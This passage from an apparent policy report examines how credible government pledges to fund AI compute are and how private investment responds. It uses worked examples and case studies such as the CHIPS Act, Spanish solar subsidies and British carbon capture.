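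But delay has some benefits. Clifford's eightfold improvement in five years is about 50% a year, so a pound spent in 2027 should buy roughly 2.3 times as much computation as a pound spent in 2025. Parsons also notes that the wait gave researchers time to adapt much of their software to machines built around AI-style processors. These benefits don't make the cancellation a good decision, since the country also lost the use of a machine for at least two years, but they do mean that a law obliging Britain to buy exactly the 2023 design would have been a poor one.

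### How expensive leaving should be

The useful question is how large the penalty for leaving a long compute programme should be, because governments will sometimes drop good programmes if there is no penalty and finish bad ones if they can never leave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement machine will cost 50 in five years. There is a 70% chance that it will then be worth 80 to the country and a 30% chance that it will be worth only 10, perhaps because new models need far less compute. There is also an even chance that an election will bring in ministers who care less about science and would value the better outcome at 40.

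If the government binds itself completely, it buys the machine whether the purchase would be good or bad. The country gains 30 with a probability of 0.7 and loses 40 with a probability of 0.3, an average gain of 9. If the government can cancel at no cost, it avoids the bad purchase, but new ministers also cancel the good one half the time. The average gain is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 30, or 10.5.

Suppose that cancelling costs the government 20, payable to the university. Before the penalty, unsympathetic ministers would gain only 10 by cancelling a machine they value at 40, so they buy it. If the machine is worth 10, cancelling gains the government 40, so it pays the 20 and cancels. The country gains 21 on average, about twice as much as under either extreme. The 20 moves from one British body to another, so the payment costs the country only the expense of raising the tax. Any penalty between 10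 and 40 gives the same result.

By this standard, the penalty for breaking the 2023 promise to Edinburgh was too low, at close to zero, and Concorde's was too high. Choosing the figure in advance is difficult. Ministers who expect to lose the next election have a motive to negotiate a high penalty, since their opponents would have to pay it. Suppliers also want it high. Only the Treasury represents taxpayers in the negotiations, and it tends to prefer no penalty at all.

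Governments can match the length of a commitment to the life of the asset. A building, a grid connection and a cooling plant stay useful whatever chips are installed, so a government is unlikely to regret them and can sensibly make them expensive to abandon. Chips are riskier to commit to, so shorter contracts suit them, with the date and rough budget of the next purchase agreed early enough to avoid a gap. The EU regulation partly does this by extending the guaranteed purchase of computing time if the operator substantially upgrades the equipment.

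Edinburgh arrived at a similar arrangement by accident. EPCC credits its selection as the first national supercomputing centre partly to the computer room and 30-megavolt-ampere power supply that the university already had. The room and power supply survived the cancellation, and builders are now extending the room from 6 to 30 megawatts for a machine that has not yet been chosen.

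## How private investment responds to promised support

The penalty for breaking a pledge matters to a company because it affects how likely the government is to pay. But a company can also wait a year, see whether the government pays, and build then. If most companies do this, a pledge meant to speed up building may delay it.

### Why companies wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account of why companies delay investment in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that spends money it cannot recover gives up the chance to decide later, when it would know more. Pavlis (2026), in *Optimal Subsidy Design for Productive Investment across Markets*, credits them and others with explaining why that chance is valuable. A company may sensibly delay a project it expects to be profitable, because the project could be worth more if the company waits a year and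 can drop it if the news is bad.

Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, applied similar mathematics to economic reforms that investors did not expect to last. An investor can leave capital where it safely earns r*, or move it to an activity that the reform favours. There it earns r, less a tax t, which is negative if the government pays a subsidy. Moving in costs ε for each unit of capital and moving out again costs θ. The investor's discount rate is ρ, and the chance that the government reverses the reform is π a year. If a reversal would be bad enough to drive the investor out again, the investor moves in only if

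t ≤ (r − r*) − ρε − π(ε + θ).

The first term on the right is the extra return from moving, and the second is the cost of moving in, spread over the years. The last term is the expected yearly loss from a reversal of the policy. If moving in and out again would waste three-quarters of the investment, a 10% yearly chance of reversal cancels out an annual subsidy worth 7.5% of the investment, and a 20% chance cancels out 15%. Rodrik assumes that investors are risk-neutral, and risk-averse investors would want a larger subsidy.

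On these figures, a generous policy that may be reversed can attract less investment than a modest one that investors trust. If a reform raises the investor's return by 10 percentage points but has a more than 13.3% chance of being reversed each year, the investor has less reason to invest than before the reform.

A company that has built a data centre will usually keep running it after support ends, so compute better fits another of Rodrik's cases, in which the investor stays and loses the benefit for good. With a discount rate of 2.5% and a 10% yearly chance of reversal, the benefit is worth only a fifth of what a permanent one would be, because 0.025/(0.025 + 0.10) = 0.2. This assumes that the asset lasts for ever. At the same rates, a benefit tied to chips that last five years is worth about 79% of what it would be without the risk of reversal. Doubt about policy therefore discourages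 spending on buildings and grid connections more than spending on chips, which is another reason for governments to make their promises about the long-lived parts the hardest to break.

Rodrik adds that doubt about a reform can be self-fulfilling. If investors stay away, the reform produces few results, and the government has less reason to defend it. A compute programme without private partners is easier to cancel for the same reason.

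### What certainty costs

A government can discourage private investors from waiting to invest by promising support that depends less on how things turn out. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) uses a small example to show how this works and why it is expensive.

A company can spend 6 on a project either now or next year. The project earns 1 in each period, for a total of 2 if built now and 1 if built next year, so it would lose money without support. Next year the government's finances will be either easy or tight, with equal probability. A unit of support costs the government 1 if they are easy and 2 if they are tight. The government pays the support next year, after everyone learns which it is, even to a company that waits until then to build.

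The cheapest plan that would cover the company's loss is to promise 8 if finances are easy and nothing if they are tight. The average support is 4, just enough to offset the loss from building now, and the expected cost to the government is also 4. But if the company waits, it can build late and gain 1 + 8 − 6 = 3 if finances are easy, and not build if they are tight. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, while building now is worth nothing.

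If finances are easy, a company that builds now earns 1 more than one that builds later. If finances are tight, the company that builds now loses 4 minus any support it receives, while one that waits loses nothing. The two cases are equally likely, so a company builds now only if support in the tight case is at least 3. Promising more support in the easy case does not encourage building now, because a late builder would receive it too.

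The cheapest plan that gets the company to build now provides support of 5 in the easy case and 3 in the tight case. The average support is still 4, but the government's expected cost rises to 5.5 because it now has to pay when money is scarce. The company is no better off, since it expects to break even under either plan. Choi and colleagues stress this point because people usually present certainty as a benefit to investors. Here, certainty serves only to stop the company from waiting, and the government gives up the freedom to adapt in order to provide it.

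The problem disappears if the government can pay only companies that built early, because it could then return to the plan of 8 and nothing. A government can tell when a data centre broke ground more easily than when a firm trained its staff. A deadline for starting construction therefore looks like a cheaper way to get early investment than a guarantee that holds in all circumstances, provided companies do not expect the government to extend it.

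### When companies only half believe the promise

Choi and colleagues assume that the government always keeps its promises. The example below extends theirs to a government that may not, using arithmetic that is not theirs. In this example, the government always pays when its finances are healthy but pays only with probability q when they are tight. Companies learn next year, before their last chance to build, whether it will pay.

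If the promise is large enough that a late builder would also want it, building now instead of waiting gains the company 1 whenever the government pays, and loses it 4 whenever the government does not. The company therefore builds now only if

(1 + q) ≥ 4(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 0.6. In the table, the government promises 5 for the easy case throughout.

| Chance that the government pays in the tight case (q) | Support it must promise for that case | Government's expected cost | Company's choice |
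|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Builds now |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 5.5 | Builds now |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5.5 | Builds now |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | – | Waits |

As long as q is at least 0.6, the government can make up for doubt by promising more, at no greater average cost, because it pays the larger sum less often. Below 0.6, a larger promise also makes waiting more attractive. For example, if q is 0.5 and the government promises 10 for the tight case, the company expects to gain 1 by building now and 1.25 by waiting.

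In the earlier data centre example, the company had to decide at once, so the government could always make up for doubt by raising its offer. When companies can wait, there may be a level of credibility below which no offer is large enough to make them build early. Below that level, the promise would lead companies to build only after they had seen the government pay.

The figure of 0.6 depends on the invented numbers, and it falls quickly as delay becomes more expensive. If the project earned 1.5 a period instead of 1, the company would build now as long as q was at least one-third. If it earned 2, the company would build now even if it were sure that the government would not pay in the tight case, as long as the promise for the easy case was large enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of what delay costs a data centre's owner suggest that the big cloud companies will build whether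 or not they trust the government's promise.

The credibility of a government's pledge probably matters most for projects that would be barely profitable, such as a European gigafactory or a national computing centre with an uncertain customer base. These are also the projects where a pledge is most likely to add capacity that companies would not have built anyway.

### New, earlier or somewhere else

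Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies announce data centres worth 100 in a country after its government makes a pledge. Without the pledge, they would have built 60 of that in the same country and 15 in a neighbouring one. They had planned another 10 for two years later and have brought it forward. They will never build a further 10. The remaining 5 is investment that nobody would otherwise have made.

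A minister will count all 100. The country's own compute rises by 30 in the near term, 15 of which would otherwise have gone to the neighbour. The world's total rises by 15 at first, but by only 5 after the date when the later projects would have been built anyway. In the race between labs, D (the additional commitment in the earlier arithmetic) is therefore between 5 and 15. In the race between states, the neighbour has lost 15 and may want to respond. A rival that reads only the announcements may respond as if the increase were 100.

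Support that brings investment forward can also make it smaller. Pavlis cites a model of renewable energy in which higher support leads companies to invest earlier but build less. A company that hurries to collect a subsidy builds for current demand, whereas it would have reason to build a larger plant if it waited until demand had grown.

Few studies separate these kinds of investment. The kinds are hard to separate even in the American programme for chip factories, which comes closest to a compute pledge in size and purpose.

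### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion for factories. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories and chipmaking equipment plants, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025. As of the end of 2025, the credit covered projects that began construction between January 2023 and the end of 2026, a deadline that discourages companies from waiting.

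Four months after the CHIPS and Science Act was signed, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2022) said that companies had announced and begun projects worth $200 billion in anticipation of the law's incentives. But its list starts in May 2020, more than two years before the law and a month before two senators proposed the original $52 billion of support. Presumably some of these companies were responding to the prospect of a subsidy and others would have built anyway. The $200 billion is also a forecast of spending over ten years.

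*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) measured the law's effect on jobs, which appear in official statistics sooner than most other results. It compared 149 American counties that already had semiconductor plants with counties that had other high-tech industries, then compared the 83 counties with chip factories, which the law mainly targeted, with counties whose semiconductor plants did other work. Semiconductor employment rose by about 110 jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, or around 12% in both. Nationally, this amounts to 15,000 to 16,000 jobs. In 2021, the industry's main association had forecast 42,000.

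The timing of the hiring is more useful here than the number of jobs, because companies acted before the money arrived and even before the promise was law. Hiring began to rise around June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill by 68 votes to 32, more than a year before the final law. Erten and colleagues conclude that the industry quickly came to see some kind of law as likely, a reasonable expectation given the wide support from both parties. Chipmakers' annual reports show that their spending on property and equipment also rose in 2021 and 2022, then stayed flat in 2023 and 2024. The government did not complete its first major awards until November 2024, and it pays them in stages as companies reach construction milestones.

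That reading is plausible, but the world was also short of chips in 2021, which gave chipmakers good reason to hire and build. The shortage affected the same counties as the law, so a comparison between counties cannot easily separate the two effects. Investment in American factory buildings rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024, but the government was also subsidising clean energy plants at the time, so the national figures don't settle the matter either.

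Erten and colleagues found that the law also added jobs outside the industry, including 136 to 203 construction jobs in each affected county, which suggests that construction went ahead. They first estimated that the law had created 28,000 to 35,000 jobs in related sectors, but in a revised version, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) lowered this to between 15,000 and 30,000, with caveats.

Companies' construction has differed from their announced plans. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began production there in late 2024. The government awarded TSMC a $6.6 billion grant and up to $5 billion in loans for three Arizona factories. Intel received the largest grant, $7.9 billion, for work in Arizona, Oregon and Ohio. It had announced the Ohio site in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025, but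 in February 2025 it delayed the start to 2030 or 2031. Intel was short of money and outside customers. The promised grant covered only a fraction of the cost and did not solve these problems, although it probably kept the project alive.

In August 2025, the Trump administration changed the terms of Intel's $7.9 billion award, of which the government had already paid about $2.2 billion. It agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips, in return for just under 10% of Intel's shares. Intel no longer had to reach most of its construction milestones to receive the money.

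This was a reversal, although Intel received the cash earlier than planned. A grant makes a factory more profitable, whereas selling shares at a fair price raises cash without changing the factory's profitability. The milestones had tied the money to construction, and the new terms largely removed that link. The next company offered a large grant may reasonably wonder whether it will have to give up shares in return. One weak company's experience does not show how much this has discouraged others. The tax credit also still offered them more than the grants did, and it depends on the tax code rather than on an agreement with officials.

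### Paying for the result

A government can also promise to buy what a company makes. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed this for vaccines in 2004. They argued that companies neglect diseases of poor countries because nobody will be able to pay for a successful vaccine, and that a government could fix this by promising to buy it. The EU's promise to buy computing time from its gigafactories works in a similar way.

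The best-known example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. That July, the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Choi and colleagues note that the contract also included an option to buy 500 million more, which resembles the plan of 5 and 3 in their example. The firm order gave Pfizer a minimum income even if demand was low, and the option let the government buy more if demand was high. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

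This success is weaker evidence for advance purchases than it seems. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had started developing the vaccine months before the contract, and other governments were also eager to buy. The government ordered doses from Moderna, another vaccine maker, but also paid nearly $1 billion towards development and trials, so Moderna's case does not show the effect of the order alone. The orders probably mattered most for manufacturing, because companies could start production before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

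Warp Speed also avoided time inconsistency almost entirely. The wait was only months, and when the vaccine was ready, the government wanted it more than it had in July and would not have refused delivery to save money. A government that promises in 2026 to buy computing time until 2032 may find that the machines are old, commercial prices have dropped and its researchers would rather go elsewhere. An advance purchase is most believable when the buyer will still need the product when it arrives, which a contract can only partly ensure.

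### Seventy years of public research money

The evidence most favourable to public spending comes from research and development. *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth* (2026) describes a University of Southampton study, led by Vincenzo De Lipsis, that used more than 280 quarters of American data from 1947 to 2017. The study estimated that each extra dollar of public R&D raised output by $2.60 to $4.30 after one year. The researchers also found signs that companies adjust their investment plans before the government spends the money, which they attribute to clear, credible commitments.

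*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes the method behind an earlier version, a structural vector autoregression that predicts public R&D, private R&D and national output in each quarter from their recent values. When public R&D is higher than predicted, the researchers treat the difference as a surprise and track the other figures over the next few years. In the earlier version, private R&D stayed higher for up to eight years.

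A weakness of this method is that companies may have known about a surprise long before it appeared in the data. De Lipsis and colleagues tried to account for what companies expected, and their result held. But results can also depend heavily on how the data are prepared. Jens Boysen-Hogrefe of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy repeated a closely related American study from 2021, which had also found that public research draws in private money, and found that its result depended on how it adjusted for inflation. With data from 1984 onwards, his estimates pointed to crowding out, meaning that public spending displaced private research. He did not test the Southampton study, but its data also begin in the early years of the Cold War, when public research was much more important to the American economy.

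Other evidence leans towards crowding in, where public support attracts private investment. Fornaro reviewed about 20 years of studies and judged that public support generally increases private R&D, though its effects on productivity are less certain and may take years to appear. He describes one earlier survey which found that about 60% of studies supported crowding in. Another, which combined 52 studies of individual firms and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, found that public money did not displace private research but added little to it.

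Military research is the closest parallel to an AI race, because governments fund it out of fear of a rival. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used changes in defence budgets to study OECD industries and French firms, and found that private R&D rose along with public R&D. Governments usually raise defence budgets for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. In *The Impact of Public Defence R&D Spending on Private R&D Spending*, Calò, Kramer and Tomasone (2025) found a similar result for EU and OECD countries between 1981 and 2023.

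During the space race of the 1960s, the US spent about 0.7% of GDP on NASA, a large and fairly firm commitment to beating a rival state. Fornaro describes a 2025 study by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, who found that the places and industries best suited to space work grew faster and patented more. But each public dollar added only about 40 cents to output, far less than in the Southampton study.

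Buying compute also differs from funding research because most research money pays scientists, whose ideas other companies can use, whereas much of the money for a supercomputer goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. Even if the Southampton figures applied in full to the four public programmes compared earlier, the programmes would add only $10–17 billion to output a year. They may well draw in private money without changing the AI frontier much.

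### Subsidies for factories

Two international studies from 2025 examined industrial subsidies in general, and both found less positive results than the research on R&D. In *Shifting Advantages*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Ruta and Sztajerowska (2025) tested whether subsidies attract foreign companies. They compared the number of new cross-border projects in industries and countries that introduced subsidies with the number in those that did not, using data on 93 manufacturing industries between 2010 and 2020.

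On average, subsidies had no effect on the number of new projects. A subsidy makes a project cheaper for a foreign company that can get it, but it also helps local competitors, and the two effects seem to cancel out. Loans and loan guarantees raised the number of new projects by about 7%, mainly in capital-intensive industries in countries that already had plenty of capital. Ruta and Sztajerowska conclude that subsidies reinforce countries' existing strengths and do not create new ones. This suggests that a subsidy alone is unlikely to turn a country into an AI power.

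The 7% increase is also small in absolute terms. The average industry in a given country attracted 0.2 new projects a year, so a 7% increase is one additional project a year for about every 70 such industries. The data record announcements, so they may include projects that were never built. They also cannot show whether a project added to worldwide investment or would otherwise have gone to another country.

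The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) examined actual spending by 482 of the world's largest manufacturers from 2005 to 2022, counting grants, tax concessions and cheap loans as subsidies. Larger subsidies did not lead companies to invest more relative to the factories and equipment they already owned. There was some evidence that companies invested slightly more in absolute terms, and tax concessions were more likely to have an effect than grants or cheap loans.

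The subsidised companies gained market share. An extra subsidy worth 1% of a company's revenue raised its share by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points, which is a lot in industries where half of all yearly changes in market share are smaller than about 0.12 points. The OECD's economists did not find that the companies became more productive. They suggest that subsidies may have let the companies cut prices or discouraged competitors from investing. They also note that a multinational may use a subsidy to pay for a factory it would have built anyway, or to build it in a different country. If this is typical, subsidies intensify competition between companies and states without adding much capacity.

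The OECD mainly compared each year's subsidies with investment in the same year, so it could miss slow effects, since a chip factory or data centre takes several years to build. Its figures also leave out government purchases of shares on favourable terms, which are common in China. The OECD and IMF studies looked at different companies, which may explain why the OECD's finding about loans seems to contradict the IMF study. The OECD's sample consists of very large companies that can usually borrow as much as they want, and governments outside China often give cheap loans to companies in trouble. A smaller foreign company building its first plant in a country may be unable to borrow without a guarantee.

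*Industrial Policies and Firm Performance* (Machado Parente, Pienknagura and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It covers 2 million firms in 38 countries between 2011 and 2018. One additional subsidy favouring domestic industry was associated with a rise of more than 1% in the average firm's capital after three years, and the rise was larger for firms short of cash. Output and productivity also rose by about 1%, but those gains faded. Younger firms gained about 2% in output within a year, against 0.5% for older ones. Governments do not choose industries at random, and the data do not show which firms in an industry received the money, so these figures are not clean estimates of the subsidies' effect.

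The pattern suggests that a loan or guarantee for compute would help Mistral, a new data centre company or even OpenAI more than it would help Microsoft.

Machado Parente and colleagues also found that a subsidy raises output less when other countries, particularly geopolitical rivals, protect the same industry. Their data end in 2018, before the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea began their large chip programmes. A government that bases its compute budget on the results of earlier subsidies may therefore expect too much, because most of its competitors will be spending at the same time.

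## What happened to private investment when governments reversed

Most studies of subsidies measure what companies do while the money lasts. Governments have also withdrawn support often enough, particularly in energy, that investment figures exist for the years before and after. A wind farm or solar plant costs a lot to build and little to run, and cannot easily be moved, so once it is finished its owner is in much the same position as the owner of a data centre's building and grid connection.

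### Three kinds of reversal

In an expected expiry, support ends on a date that companies knew in advance, which gives them a reason to finish building before the deadline. In a surprise cancellation, a government withdraws an offer while companies are still planning. In a retroactive cut, it lowers what it pays companies that have already built.

The data centre in the earlier example cost 100 and earned 70, and the government had promised the company another 40. If the company knows the offer closes next December, it builds before then and gains 10. If the government cancels without warning before construction starts, the company loses what it spent on designs, perhaps 5. If the government refuses to pay after the data centre is built, the company loses 30.

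The risk that a government will withdraw its support can speed up investment or discourage it. *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk* (Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort) finds that a higher risk leads a company to invest sooner but build less. In Rodrik's model, investors stay away from a reform that they expect to fail. Both results make sense if companies that have already built keep their subsidy in the first case and lose it in the second. A government that has always paid the owners of existing plants can therefore speed up investment by setting a closing date, but one that has cut such payments may only discourage it.

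### The American wind credit

In 1992 Congress gave new wind farms a tax credit of 1.5 cents, rising with inflation, for each kilowatt-hour they generated in their first ten years. The credit was always open to new farms only until a set date. Congress let it lapse in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time restored it some months later and backdated the renewal. It lapsed again at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it within days. Farms already running kept their credits throughout.

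Wind developers rushed to finish projects before each tax credit deadline and built much less the following year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012). The table shows the three later lapses, with the 2001 and 2003 figures from FMLink's *2003 near-record year for wind power; tax credit loss hurts 2004 prospects* (2004) and the 2013 figure from Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth*.

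| Deadline | Built in the year before it | Built in the year after it | Average of the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | 1,696 MW | about 410 MW | about 1,050 MW |
| End of 2003 | 1,687 MW | about 390 MW | about 1,040 MW |
| End of 2012 | about 13,300 MW | 1,087 MW | about 7,200 MW |

The averages suggest that the deadlines mostly changed when developers built, rather than how much they built. The average for 2012 and 2013 is higher than the 4,850 MW they built in 2014. But the industry also failed to grow between the first two pairs of years, whereas it grew every year from 2005 to 2009, when Congress renewed the credit without a gap. More states were requiring utilities to buy renewable power in those years, so the credit doesn't explain all of that growth.

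The slump of 2013 is the most instructive, because the credit was available for nearly the whole year. The industry installed no large turbines in the second quarter, according to RMI, an American energy research group. Planning a wind farm takes a year or more, and in 2012 developers had no reason to plan for a year in which the credit might not exist, so few projects were ready when it was renewed. The renewal also let farms qualify by starting construction before the end of 2013, so few developers had any reason to finish by then.

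Wind construction also fell in 2010, when the tax credit had not lapsed, because the financial crisis left fewer investors with tax bills to offset, electricity demand was weak and natural gas was cheap. Cheap gas probably hurt wind in 2013 too, but it explains the whole pattern poorly, because gas prices would have had to rise and fall in time with Congress's deadlines.

Building also bunched up when Congress later phased out the credit gradually, cutting it by 20% a year from 2017 to 2019. The U.S. Energy Information Administration attributed much of the 2019 increase in building to that schedule.

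### Spanish solar

In 2007 the Spanish government promised solar plants a price of more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, about ten times the wholesale price of electricity. Companies had until September 2008 to qualify. Spain's solar capacity rose from 690 MW at the end of 2007 to about 3,400 MW a year later, far more than the government had planned or wanted to pay for.

Spain's first reversal affected only new solar plants. From September 2008 the government lowered the price it offered them and capped how many it would support. Companies installed just 70 MW in 2009, the head of the industry association said in Energia.gr's *Spain photovoltaic installations plunge in 09 as rules change*. Up to this point, Spain's experience resembled an extreme version of what happened with the American wind credit.

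The second reversal was retroactive. At the end of 2010 the government limited the hours for which existing plants could earn the guaranteed price. It stopped offering support to new plants in January 2012, and in 2013 it replaced the guaranteed price with a "reasonable return" that it could revise every few years. By then the electricity system had built up a debt of more than €25 billion because Spanish consumers paid less for electricity than the system cost.

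Spain's broken promise on solar prices is close to a pure case of Kydland and Prescott's problem. Owners kept generating at the lower price because they had already paid for their panels and sunlight is free. Figures in de l'Épine's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in Spain* (2024) show that solar capacity never fell. The government lost almost no electricity, but construction of new solar plants nearly stopped.

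| Year | Solar capacity added in Spain |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 485 MW |
| 2012 | 359 MW |
| 2013 | 127 MW |
| 2014–2016 | 73 MW a year |
| 2017 | 180 MW |
| 2018 | 350 MW |
| 2019 | 5,322 MW |
| 2023 | 9,327 MW |

Foreign owners sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investors. Spanish owners could not use it, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld the cuts in 2016. *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) counts 52 claims. Spain had lost 27 of them, though some of those awards were still being challenged. *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (Chambers and Partners, 2025) reports that investors claimed more than €10 billion in total.

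Many investors that won awards against Spain have not been paid. Spain made its first payment in June 2025, about €32 million on an award that a Japanese company had won. The European Commission has barred Spain from paying a €101 million award to EU investors because it considers the payment illegal state aid. By October 2026, investors counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, plus more than €595 million in financial and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Spain left the treaty in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments until 2045.

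The Concorde treaty held partly because France wanted the aeroplane and could take Britain to court. The Energy Charter Treaty let investors claim compensation, but they are still trying to collect it more than a decade later. A minister setting a budget in 2013 could reasonably expect a later government to deal with those claims.

Investors asked for more after the cuts. Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, studied Spanish solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to make steam. It estimated that, because of policy uncertainty, the government would have to offer almost 20% more support than before to keep the plants attractive to investors, even if they became 30% cheaper to build. In The World's *Spanish government plan takes wind out of sails* (2013), the manager of a Danish energy fund ruled out new investment in Spain because it was "not stable enough".

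Much of the slump has a simpler explanation than distrust of the government. From 2012 the government offered no support for new plants, and solar power still cost more to produce than it sold for on the market, so new plants would have lost money whether or not companies trusted the government. Spain was also in a deep recession, and falling demand for electricity left it with too many power stations.

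*The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021) tries to isolate the effect of retroactive subsidy cuts by comparing EU countries that made them with those that did not, from 2000 to 2017. It found that the cuts lowered the rate of investment by about 45% for solar and 16% for onshore wind. Governments that cut payments to existing plants often cut support for new ones at about the same time, so these estimates may still include some of the effect of reduced support for new plants.

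Private investment in Spanish renewable power returned when companies depended less on government support. In 2017 the government held two auctions for plants that had to be connected by the end of 2019. The winners bid so low that they were guaranteed little more than a minimum income. pv magazine's *Spain reaches 8.7 GW of cumulative solar* (2020) reports that 5.7 GW of the 6.46 GW of renewable power Spain added in 2019 came from those auctions. In 2023 companies built more than 7 GW of large solar plants without any subsidy. Panels had become cheap enough that investors no longer had to trust Spain's promises, so this growth is poor evidence that Spain had regained their trust.

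### British carbon capture

In November 2007 the British government launched a competition to build the country's first large plant for carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from a power station and stores it underground. The government planned to pay the whole construction cost and have the plant running by 2014. In October 2011 it broke off talks with the last remaining bidder because they could not agree on a price.

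The UK government tried again to fund carbon capture in April 2012, offering £1 billion for construction and a guaranteed price for the electricity. Eight bids arrived by July. The energy department chose two projects, one led by Shell at Peterhead in Scotland and one called White Rose in Yorkshire, and paid three-quarters of their design costs. In November 2015, a month before the final bids were due, the Treasury withdrew the £1 billion. Both developers dropped their projects.

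The two competitions cost the government £168 million, and in January 2017 Britain still had no large CCS plant, according to the National Audit Office's *Carbon capture and storage* (2017). The energy department had designed the second competition so that it could withdraw cheaply, and it paid only £1.3 million extra for closing early. The auditors gave it some credit for this, but the developers had spent roughly £27 million of their own money on designs, and the department had not thought hard enough about how failure would affect investors' confidence.

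An exit that costs the government almost nothing is convenient for taxpayers, but it gives a developer little reason to believe the second stage will go ahead. Both bidders seem to have depended on the £1 billion, since they gave up as soon as the government withdrew it.

The cancellation probably stopped at most one project from being built. White Rose had no partner to run the storage site and was struggling to attract outside finance, so the auditors thought it could not have met the competition's terms. Shell's project was more likely to go ahead, but few later plants could have shared its pipeline. The department's estimate of what consumers would pay towards the projects had also risen, from between £2 billion and £6 billion when the competition began to between £3.9 billion and £8.9 billion by 2015. The projects needed about £170 for each megawatt-hour of electricity when the wholesale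 price was about £45.

The Treasury therefore had reasons to change its mind. The original promise was partly at fault, because the department had never agreed with the Treasury how much consumers should pay over the life of the projects. The promise of a supercomputer in Edinburgh later had much the same weakness.

After 2015, developers waited nine years for the next firm offer. In October 2024 the government promised up to £21.7 billion over 25 years for projects in north-west and north-east England, and the first project secured its finance that December. Under the new terms the state took on more of the risk of storing the gas, as the auditors had predicted investors would demand. Lost trust does not account for the whole increase in funding, because the larger sum also covers more projects and many years of running costs.

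### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. The law envisaged up to $88 billion of support, mostly through loan and price guarantees, and set a goal of producing 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation was perhaps the closest American precedent for a large public guarantee programme meant to relieve a strategic shortage.

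Private companies began to leave well before the government did. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned the Colony shale project in Colorado because costs were rising and oil prices had weakened, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. The Reagan administration disliked the synthetic fuels programme, and Congress took back part of its money in 1984. In December 1985 Congress ended the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's power to make new awards, and the corporation closed in April 1986. The plants that had received federal support could produce less than a tenth of the fuel planned for 1987.

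Falling oil prices explain most of this. American refiners paid about $35 a barrel in 1981 and less than $15 in 1986, which left synthetic fuel far too expensive. Most companies had already decided to pull out by the time the government reversed its policy. A law that forced the government to keep spending would have produced more plants, but nobody would have wanted to buy their fuel at a price that covered its cost.

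The contracts the government had signed fared better than the corporation. Union Oil kept receiving a guaranteed price for shale oil until it closed its Colorado plant in 1991. The sponsors of a coal gas plant in North Dakota defaulted on their government-backed loan in 1985 when officials refused more help. The Department of Energy repaid the lenders, took over the plant and sold it. The sponsors lost their investment, but the plant kept producing gas because it was cheap to run.

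### The American clean energy cutback

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 promised tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that supply them, in many cases until at least 2032. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended or shortened many of them. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit on 30 September 2025. To qualify, solar and wind projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin production by the end of 2027. The law also removed some credits for factories and set earlier end dates for others, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts* describes.

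The law combined different kinds of reversal. Car buyers got less than three months' notice that their credit would expire, and they rushed to buy. Solar and wind farms already running kept their credits. A company that had built a battery factory in 2024 was worse off, because it had counted on the government subsidising its customers' purchases for years.

US clean investment reached a record $277 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *EV sales drop caused decline in US clean investments, report finds*. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that investment in the third quarter of 2026 was $59 billion, 22% lower than a year earlier. Spending on zero-emission cars had fallen 42% from its record in the quarter before the tax credit for them ended.

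Companies had cancelled $29 billion of planned factories since 2018, about $23 billion (79%) of it in 2025. In the last three months of that year, they cancelled $8 billion of factories and roughly $9 billion of energy and industrial projects, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor US Q4 2025*. Factory cancellations fell to $450 million in the third quarter of 2026, but companies also announced only $2 billion of new factories, down from $11 billion the quarter before. Cancellations of energy and industrial projects were still about $8 billion.

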